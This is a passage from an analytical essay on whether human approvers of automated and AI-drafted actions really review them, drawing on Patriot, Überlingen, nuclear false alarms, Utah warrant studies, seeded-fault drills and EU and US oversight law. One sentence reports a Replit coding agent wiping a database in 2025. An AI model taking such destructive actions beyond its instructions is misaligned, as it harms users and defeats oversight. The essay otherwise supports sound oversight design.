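The crew's training had also taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. The computer's criteria were loose too, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and not just those that Iraq might have. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft was about to change its flight path. But if the target had been a real missile, the crew could have been killed while they waited.

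On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. The board also reported that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the main fighting, while nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas that Patriot defended, which shows how unsafe this trust was.

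Suppose, for illustration, that the software recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one flight in a thousand for a missile. It would produce 41 false classifications and nine correct ones, so more than four in five would be wrong. A crew that had seen only the 99.9% accuracy on friendly aircraft would have good reason to trust the screen, but even modest trust would be too much unless the crew had another way to check.

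### Überlingen: a correct instruction that the crew rejected

The collision over Überlingen in southern Germany involved the opposite error. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet. Both carried TCAS, a device that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units exchange signals so that one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend.

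According to Germany's accident investigators, both aircraft's devices gave a first warning of nearby traffic fifty seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the air traffic controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, told the Tupolev to descend. After another seven seconds, the Tupolev's device issued a spoken instruction to climb, and the Boeing's issued one to descend, which the Boeing's crew obeyed.

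One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that the device's instruction was to climb. Another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated the order to descend and gave the wrong position for the other aircraft. The Tupolev kept descending, and the two aircraft collided 36 seconds after the devices issued their instructions. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

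The Tupolev's crew had good reasons to trust the controller, who had a radar picture of the whole area and normally decides who flies where. But the controller could not see the devices' instructions and did not know that the Boeing was descending too. The rules for conflicts between a controller and the device were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the investigators counted this among the causes. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the device, even when a controller contradicts it.

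Timing may also have mattered. The controller had already ordered the crew to descend when the device contradicted the order, so following the device meant reversing a decision with half a minute left. Similarly, asking the night operator for a first judgement before the plan appears may protect against bad advice, but committing early can also make someone slower to accept good advice. The parallel is loose, because the pilots were obeying the controller and had not worked out an answer of their own.

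A rule to always follow the machine over a human would have saved both aircraft. That rule makes sense for TCAS because the device chooses from a few simple manoeuvres that engineers tested in advance. Nobody could justify it for a novel countermeasure, because the AI may propose almost anything.

### Judging the warning and judging the response

In the nuclear cases, officers had to judge whether an attack was real. Over Überlingen, both crews accepted that another aircraft was dangerously close, and the Tupolev's crew had to judge whether to climb or descend. The Patriot crews had to judge whether the system had classified the target correctly, but once they accepted the classification, the response was almost automatic. The night operator has to judge both the malware warning and the two countermeasures.

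Hart and Goldwater asked officials whether one command should both assess an attack and manage the response. Nobody they asked wanted to combine the two jobs, because both would be done under extreme pressure and involved different considerations. The senators recommended keeping the jobs separate, although they admitted that hardly anyone had studied the question formally.

Planners had already written the main responses. Under Carter and Reagan, the government built options for launching missiles on warning or under attack into the SIOP, the American nuclear war plan, according to the National Security Archive (2019). A 1975 report had calculated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. At Strategic Air Command, a siren sent trained crews to aircraft that stood ready. Because of this preparation, the duty controller did not have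 to ask how long the response would take or how to call it off, and could act two minutes after the first reading.

A drawback of written responses is that they carry their writers' assumptions into every later emergency. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* argues that procedures built on the belief that an attack may come at any minute will also shape what officers regard as sound judgement. Bruce Blair, a critic cited by the National Security Archive, thought the option of launching under attack weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already happened.

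If NORAD's computer had also drafted a new plan in June 1980, to scatter the bombers among civilian airports and clear the sky of airliners, the officers' three reasons for doubting the attack would not have helped them judge the plan. They would have had to find out which runways were long enough for a bomber, where the fuel was, and whether hundreds of airliners could land in time. They would also have needed a simulation, despite its gaps, to predict the plan's effects. Satellites and radars can detect missiles in the air, but not the effects of a plan that hasn't been carried out.

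Because the warnings were false, they never had to judge whether the response was any good. Had the attack been real, they could have started that harder task only after checking the warning. In November 1979 the check took nearly six minutes, even on Brown's favourable account and with satellites and radars built for the purpose. At that pace, the night operator would have about two minutes left to judge the filter rule and the isolation plan.

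One person could ring the substation to find out whether the malware is real while another reads the plan, which would not be carried out until both had finished. This would follow Hart and Goldwater's advice and also keep the person checking the warning from seeing a finished plan for responding to it. The control room would need a second trained person at 2 a.m.

### What would have happened if nobody had acted

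Doing nothing had different effects in different cases, which matters because a person who runs out of time has in practice chosen to do nothing.

| Case | If the person had done nothing | If the machine's threat had been real |
|---|---|---|
| Duty officer, October 1979 | No call to senior officials, which is what the officer chose | Leaders might have learned of the attack only when the missile landed |
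| Strategic Air Command, June 1980 | Bombers stay parked, with no harm | Many bombers might not escape |
| Petrov, September 1983 | Unclear, since higher posts may have received the alarm automatically | Leaders lose some time to prepare retaliation |
| Patriot crew, 23 March 2003 | No missile fired, and the Tornado probably survives | The missile may hit the battery's radar |
| Tupolev crew, July 2002 | The aircraft stays level and the Boeing passes about 1,100 feet below | The threat was real |

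Doing nothing would have been harmless in almost every row, but mainly because the threats were false. The Tupolev faced a real threat, and staying level would have been safe only because the Boeing was descending. If neither crew had acted, the planes would probably have collided. The night operator can't count on a threat being false or on someone else averting it, so the utility has to set a default for each step in advance.

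### What famous cases leave out

No Soviet attack ever came, so an officer who rejected every warning unread would have had a perfect record. The nuclear cases therefore show people catching false warnings, but no number of false alarms can show how often they would have dismissed a true one, which is another form of the false rejection rate. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) describes the case that comes closest to a test with real missiles. In March 1980 Soviet forces launched missiles in an exercise, and the possible path of one covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers ended the conference after five minutes, after establishing that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. They settled the question by waiting for the impact, which would be no use in a real attack.

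People also remember cases for their outcomes. Seventeen months before Überlingen, two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's order to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb. About a hundred people were hurt, but the aircraft missed each other, and few people outside aviation have heard of the incident. The pilots made much the same choice in both cases, but a collection of famous disasters would include only Überlingen. An approval that seems successful attracts even less attention. If an operator approves a filter rule with a silent defect and no supply shortage occurs before somebody removes the rule, the utility will record the approval as a good decision.

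Many errors were never recorded. NORAD told the Senate investigators that its equipment sent out false data perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody kept a record of this before June 1980. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are known, but that confidence doesn't extend to the smaller ones, which would show how often officers hesitated or guessed.

On 28 May 1980, six days before the first June alarm, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the backup command post's display showed 9,000 for about as long. Nobody called a conference, but NORAD started a technical investigation, which had not found the fault by the time the fault recurred on 3 June. The public learned of the incident only in 2012, when the National Security Archive published the documents.

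## Audits and legal tests: telling a real review from a rubber stamp

To judge its approvers, a utility has to examine the review itself. It can't rely on what happens after approval, because most plans are sound and a silent defect may never come to light. Ghanem lists conditions that a human check should meet and pairs each with something an organisation can measure. The table below adapts the list to the night operator and adds a condition, the use of evidence from sources other than the drafter.

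| Sign of a real review | How the utility could measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Let experienced engineers judge similar plans with no deadline, and compare their times with the approval window | An operator may have the time and not use it |
| Competence without the machine | Hide the drafter's summary and the verifier's result, and count the planted faults the operator finds | Skill shown on a quiet afternoon may be missing at 2 a.m. |
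| Evidence from outside the drafter | Check the log for a phone call, a separate sensor or an old record | The source may have nothing to do with the fault |
| Authority to refuse | Find out what managers did after past refusals, and time a stop order in a drill | Nobody may have refused anything yet |
| Catch rate | Mix planted bad plans with good ones and count the rejections | The planted faults may be easier than the drafter's own |

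The first four signs make a real review possible, and the fifth shows whether it works. Failing one of the first four can be enough to show that a review isn't real, without testing it with planted faults. For example, if experienced engineers need 25 minutes to judge an isolation plan, the night operator can't do it properly in eight. Ghanem argues that an organisation should not count such an operator as oversight at all.

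Authority is the hardest of these to see in a log. An operator may have the formal power to refuse but may also remember a colleague who got into trouble for refusing a plan that turned out to be sound. Wrong refusals are also easier to notice than wrong approvals. Rejecting the filter may let the malware reach the main lines eight minutes later, whereas the factory signal lost by approving it could go unnoticed until January. An operator who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to approve.

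### Two hundred approvals in a row

Suppose that one draft in twenty is bad and a reviewer has approved the last 200 in a row. We would expect about ten of those drafts to be bad, and the chance that all 200 were good is about 1 in 29,000, so the reviewer has almost certainly let some bad ones through. The reviewer is also unlikely to be catching many bad drafts, because even someone who caught 30% of them, and never rejected a good one, would approve 200 in a row only about one time in twenty.

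Ghanem concludes that, in general, an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing its work, but this holds only if the errors reach the operator. If a verifier first removes nine in ten of the bad drafts and none of the good ones, 200 drafts will contain about one bad draft on average, and roughly a third of such runs will contain none. If it removes 99% of the bad drafts, nine runs in ten will contain none, so a perfect approver and one who never looks will usually have identical records.

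The utility therefore needs the fault rate of the drafts that reach the approver, not the rate at which the drafter makes mistakes. It can estimate this by having engineers examine a random sample of approved drafts without a deadline. If ten of the 200 were bad, a sample of 60 would include at least one 97% of the time. The engineers will miss some faults too, so the estimate will probably be low. A fault rate measured on routine filter rules may also be far too low for a novel countermeasure.

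A plausible rejection rate doesn't prove that an approver is really reviewing the drafts. An approver who knows that 5% of drafts are bad could reject one in twenty at random. The rejection rate would match the fault rate, but the approver would catch only 5% of the bad drafts.

### Planting faults

The utility knows which plans are bad when it seeds the faults itself. Ten seeded faults are enough for a rough test. If an approver must catch at least four to pass, someone with a true catch rate of 60% would fail about 5% of the time, and someone who catches 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, would pass about 4% of the time. Distinguishing a 60% catch rate from a 45% one with similar confidence would take well over a hundred seeded faults.

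The test needs good plans as well, or an approver could pass by rejecting everything. Ten good and ten bad plans at eight minutes each take two hours and forty minutes. But half of those plans are bad, and people search harder when bad cases are common. If the ten bad plans were a realistic 5% of the total, each operator would have to review 200 plans, which would take almost 27 hours. Most utilities would have to use the short version and treat its result as optimistic, especially as the operators would know that nobody would lose power.

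Ghanem recommends keeping the set of test faults secret and changing it regularly, because an adversary who knows the faults can work around them. Operators also talk to one another, so later shifts will soon know about a fault that an earlier shift missed. If a utility plants faults among live requests instead, it must make sure that a bad plan can't run even if someone approves it.

### Thirty-three thousand search warrants

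American judges who review police requests for search warrants do a job similar to the approver's. An officer writes an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts, and the judge decides whether it gives enough reason to expect evidence of a crime. This standard, probable cause, is fairly low. *Unwarranted Warrants* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), the largest study of the process, covers 33,465 applications in Utah's electronic warrant system from March 2017 to January 2020.

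Excluding applications that officers withdrew, judges approved 93% at the first attempt and 98% eventually. The median review took about three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less. The system recorded when a judge opened each application and when the judge decided, so these times include anything else the judge did in between.

The approval rate alone can't show whether the judges reviewed well. They turned down about 70 of every 1,000 applications at the first attempt. Those 70 could have been the only bad ones, or the judges could have approved another 140 bad ones. de Figueiredo and colleagues had no independent measure of how many applications deserved approval, and couldn't obtain the text of the rejected ones.

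Review times are ambiguous too, at least in ordinary cases. Many applications are for blood tests of suspected drunk drivers and differ little except in names, place and date. Court officials told The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) that a judge might have read an earlier version of an application, or might be reading the same facts in several related ones. But even without the drink-driving cases, the median approval took only 3 minutes 11 seconds, and excluding resubmitted and nearly identical applications changed little. The Utah Judiciary disputes the study and told KSL NewsRadio that it contained inaccuracies and had problems with its methods.

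A short review time is strong evidence of a rubber stamp when nobody could have read the document that fast. One judge took 46 seconds to approve an application of nearly 2,700 words for a night-time raid in which police could enter without knocking. Reading it would have taken more than four minutes even at 650 words a minute, which is far above normal reading speed. Another judge spent 39 seconds on an application form that mistakenly listed a rose gold iPhone as the premises to search. The warrant repeated the mistake and contained nothing to identify whose phone it was. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or only partly read at least half of the warrants they approved.

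Long reviews are harder to interpret. The median denial took almost seven minutes, more than twice as long as the median approval, even though a judge can stop at the first missing element. De Figueiredo and colleagues think judges expect to approve, and slow down only when something looks wrong. Judges also have to write a reason for a denial, which takes time.

The researchers read in full 231 randomly chosen warrants that judges had approved. They had expected most to be justified, and found several with little or no basis. In one case, police had found a stolen gun under a car seat and obtained permission to take DNA from two people without explaining what the DNA had to do with the gun. Most quick approvals may well have been correct, but when most requests are sound, a judge who approves them unread will also be correct most of the time.

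Differences between judges are more revealing. Judges in the same district took turns on call and so should have received broadly similar applications, yet some approved nearly all of them and others fewer than 80%. Suppose two judges see the same 100 applications, and one approves 98 while the other approves 80. Whatever the right answers are, they must have made at least 18 errors between them. The Utah comparison is less clean, because officers told the researchers that they sometimes held an application back until a more favourable judge was on duty. A utility could avoid this problem by giving all its operators the same plans in a drill.

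Even a judge who reads every word of an affidavit may not discover that a claim in it is false. De Figueiredo and colleagues note that, according to later investigations, officers lied under oath to obtain the warrant for the 2020 raid in which police killed Breonna Taylor in Louisville, Kentucky. The night operator has the same problem with the drafter's summary, so a phone call to a substation may be more useful than a second reading.

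### What European and American rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override or reverse it. Organisations that use such systems must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties resemble several of the signs in the table. But the Act sets no minimum review time or catch rate, and an organisation can satisfy much of it through design and training without showing that any particular review was real. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks in general describe what overseers should be able to do but rarely address whether they can do it at each decision.

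The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

It isn't clear whether Article 14 would cover the night operator's drafter. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity, but under its preamble, components meant solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count. A drafter that only writes filter rules would probably fall outside the list. One that also decides which substations run on local settings does more than cybersecurity, and a court could reasonably treat it as part of operating the grid.

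Colorado comes closer to demanding proof. On 19 November 2026 its attorney general adopted rules for a law on automated decisions about people, in fields such as hiring, lending and housing. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, explains how they work for employers. If a recruiter sees a candidate's AI score before or while deciding, the rules presume that the score influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person:

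- analysed substantial information other than the AI system's output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority and the expertise for an independent review.

Decisions that went against the AI system's output also count as evidence of a real review. An employer whose manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list has no evidence to rebut the presumption.

The evidence helps determine whether the law covers the tool, but the rules don't require a real review of every decision. A separate part of the law lets a rejected candidate ask for a human review, which the employer must finish within 45 days and without help from AI. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Staney reports that the rules are not yet final and that a court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

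California's rules start on the same day. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply when a business makes a significant decision about a person without human involvement. Involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A real review therefore exempts the decision, which gives businesses a reason to do one, or at least to document one.

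| | EU, Article 14 | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a real review affects | Whether a high-risk system complies | Whether the law covers the tool | Whether the rules cover the tool |
| Time to review | No minimum | Time reasonably necessary | Not part of the three-part test |
| Evidence besides the AI output | Not a separate requirement | Substantial information | Any other relevant information |
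| Measured catch rate | No | No | No |
| Would it reach the grid drafter? | Uncertain | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |

The two American laws concern decisions about individuals, and a filter rule is not a decision about an individual. Colorado's law also explicitly excludes anti-malware tools and firewalls, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*. A utility could still borrow Colorado's list of evidence. An operator who reads only the drafter's brief and the verifier's panel would fail the first item, because machines produce both. An operator who also calls an engineer about supply shortages would have a much better case for meeting it. The item on disagreement is the weakest, because an organisation can produce disagreements by rejecting a few harmless plans.

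### Does an approver make a flawed system acceptable?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. The policies then make faulty systems look acceptable, because an agency can answer every objection by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. Green wants agencies to show that a system is suitable, and that the proposed oversight works, before they use the system.

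This could happen at a utility. In the earlier arithmetic, an approver who caught 13.6% of bad drafts and wrongly rejected 3% of good ones lowered the share of bad plans only from 5% to about 4.5%. Managers who would not let the drafter run alone, but accept it because an operator signs, take on nearly all of the risk they meant to avoid.

Madeleine Elish objects that when an automated system fails, blame falls on the nearest human, who may have had little control over it, while the technology keeps its reputation. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the people who supervise these systems to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. After a blackout, the night operator's log would record an approval at 2:07 a.m., but not that the operator had eight minutes to judge a plan that engineers might need 25 minutes to assess.

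Drills with seeded faults could protect the operator here. If the utility's own drills had shown that operators caught only one bad plan in ten, managers would have to explain why they relied on those operators. That also gives managers a reason not to run the drills. Colorado's approach helps with this because it requires the employer, not the recruiter, to produce the evidence.

Others think that giving up human control would be worse. In a statement from the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Mitchell and colleagues also want people to supervise AI agents, although they consider current methods harmful. If they are right that nobody can foresee every way a flexible agent might fail, the advance evidence Green asks for can't fully cover a novel countermeasure.

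Much of the disagreement depends on what control means. If it means approving each action, the experiments give Green considerable but not complete support, since participants in Yan's study who reviewed every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones. But people can also control a system by deciding what it may do, answering for the results and being able to stop it. Ghanem argues that these three jobs need a person and that approving individual actions often doesn't. Someone could accept Burnham's principle and still let the filter rule run without a signature. It is harder to justify running the isolation plan that way, because a stop button is of little use once fourteen substations have lost their connection.

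### Four remedies and their cost in minutes

If a utility finds that its approvals are close to rubber stamps, it can try to improve the approver's performance or ask less of them. None of the evidence in this table comes from people judging novel countermeasures.

| Remedy | Cost within the approval window | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drills with seeded faults | None, but almost three hours per operator for each round | Experiments on visual search |
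| Second approver | None if both read at once, several minutes if one has to wake up and log in | Two readers per X-ray in breast screening |
| Reversible first step | Seconds, if the screen separates the steps | Engineering practice and incidents |
| Limits agreed in advance | None, but months of earlier work | Yan's experiment, in which people's own rules gave weak protection |

Drills seem to make people more willing to raise an alarm. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, who had shown that people miss rare targets, reported in 2007 that short spells of practice with frequent targets and full feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. Participants needed less evidence to report a target, but were no better at telling targets from clutter. A drill with the same effect would make an approver catch more bad plans but also reject more good ones, which helps only where a bad plan does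 much more harm than a delay. Ghanem also cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey in which experts who had grown careless with a reliable machine became vigilant again when its reliability varied.

A second approver has a similar drawback. Suppose two people each catch 60% of bad plans and wrongly reject 10% of good ones, their errors are independent, and a plan runs only if both approve. Together they catch 84% of the bad plans but reject 19% of the good ones. With the original losses of 100 for a bad plan and 20 for a rejection, the average loss rises from 4.5 with one approver to about 5.3 with two, which is worse than running every draft. If a bad plan causes a loss of 500, the second approver cuts the average loss from 12.5 to about 8.5. A second approver is therefore worth adding for the isolation plan but probably not for the filter.

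Those figures assume independence, but two operators who read the same brief are likely to miss the same gap. Each may also read less carefully because the other is reading. Many European breast-screening programmes have two people read each X-ray, and studies have found that this detects more cancers. When the readers disagree, the programme can refer the case to a third reader or a discussion, but a utility with eight minutes has little time for either. The EU's AI Act also requires two people's approval for systems that use faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

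Starting with a reversible step changes the calculation more than either of these, because a wrong approval then does less damage. If the utility can undo a bad filter before the loss exceeds 20, the assumed loss from a rejection, no reviewer can do better than letting the filter run. Ghanem calls reversibility the most important criterion for letting a machine act alone, and gives the example of a coding agent from the company Replit that wiped a database in 2025. The agent's instructions did not prevent the damage, but the company was able to recover the data from a stored copy of the system.

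A reversible step is not much safer if nobody knows it needs reversing. The filter's silent defect does no harm until a supply shortage, which comes about twice a year. An automatic expiry deals with this quite well. If the filter switches off after 24 hours unless somebody renews it, the factories have about a 0.5% chance of missing a signal in that time, compared with 86% if it stays on for a year. The engineers would also have a whole day rather than eight minutes to examine the rule before renewing it.

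Limits agreed in advance can build in such precautions. Ghanem describes an *action envelope*, a set of reversible actions that a named, accountable person has authorised the machine to take at its own speed. People check a sample of the actions afterwards. An envelope for the grid might allow any filter that expires within a day and affects fewer than twenty substations. When there are many requests, Ghanem expects sampled checks to catch more errors than requiring a person to approve every action, but presents this as a hypothesis to be tested.

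The isolation plan would fall outside the envelope, because crews need hours to reconnect the substations. Under Ghanem's scheme, it needs informed approval, and the machine may not act if the window is too short for a competent review. That is a strict rule for a utility under attack, since failing to act can also do harm. Ghanem wrote the scheme for software, and accepts that physical systems, where many actions can't be undone, need separate treatment. The utility could reduce the problem by preparing beforehand, for example by installing a separate radio link that reconnects a substation in minutes. If the link passes regular tests, isolation becomes a reversible step too.
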